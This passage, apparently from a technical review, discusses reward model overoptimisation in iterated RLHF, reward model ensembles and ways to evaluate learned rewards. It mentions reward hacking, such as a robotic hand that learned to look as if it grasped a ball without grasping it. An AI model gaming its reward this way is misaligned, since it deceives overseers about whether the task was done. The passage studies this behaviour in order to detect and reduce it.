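Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds on a small language model, again with a larger reward model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round it stayed positive, but some over-optimisation remained, and most methods improved little after the third. Training on the labels from all rounds worked better than training on only the newest. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was safest, because a badly over-optimised policy often failed to recover even with a better reward model.

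Tien and colleagues had less success with their robots. They ran 50 rounds, adding comparisons that involved ten runs of the latest policy in each. The policies remained poor, while the error on test comparisons stayed very low. Ten new runs may have had little effect compared with the original data, and both networks continued training from their earlier state instead of starting afresh.

New labels also can't correct errors that the person labelling doesn't see. Gao and colleagues recall a robotic hand from the 2017 work that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced this behaviour.

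### Ensembles

If one network in an ensemble scores the dive 40 and another scores it −20, a cautious agent that uses the lower score avoids the dive. But the reward models in an ensemble can all make the same error, just as the dynamics models trained only on dry roads can. The signed distance in the feeding task would probably mislead every member of an ensemble.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combined ensembles with cautious optimisation. Wolf and colleagues call this approach promising but note that simple averaging brought limited gains. In their own experiments with 70-million-parameter networks, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, using either the average or the lowest score gave results close to those from pooling all the labels. Pooling needs only one reward model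 during policy training, so an ensemble seems most useful when new labels are unavailable.

### Testing the reward model where the policy goes

Accuracy on held-out comparisons can reveal that a network has memorised its labels, but it poorly predicts what happens when the learned reward is optimised. Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5 per cent led to worse policies than others with 98.5 per cent. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal validation loss hold up equally well under optimisation, but their proxies all had the same design and data source.

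Comparing the learned reward directly with the true one has the same weakness if the comparison uses the training data. EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions, ignoring differences that don't affect the best policy. It gave these results for the feeding task (lower is better).

| Labels | On the labelled behaviour | On behaviour during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Without errors | 0.165 | 0.130 |
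| With random errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from noisy labels looks better on the labelled behaviour but worse on the behaviour that optimising it produces. Outside a simulation, nobody has the true reward to compare with. The practical substitute is to train a policy on the learned reward, show people its behaviour beside the best recorded behaviour, and check whether the reward model ranks the two as people do. A few such comparisons would have revealed the spinning arm, but this method requires a training run for every reward model tested.

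Public benchmarks for language reward models avoid that problem by giving each model a single score on a fixed set of comparisons. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* addresses the more specific question of which policy behaviours will change, in which direction and by how much, when a developer changes the reward model in a known way. To test its forecasts, the study adds preferences of known strength to the training data and measures how the policy responds.
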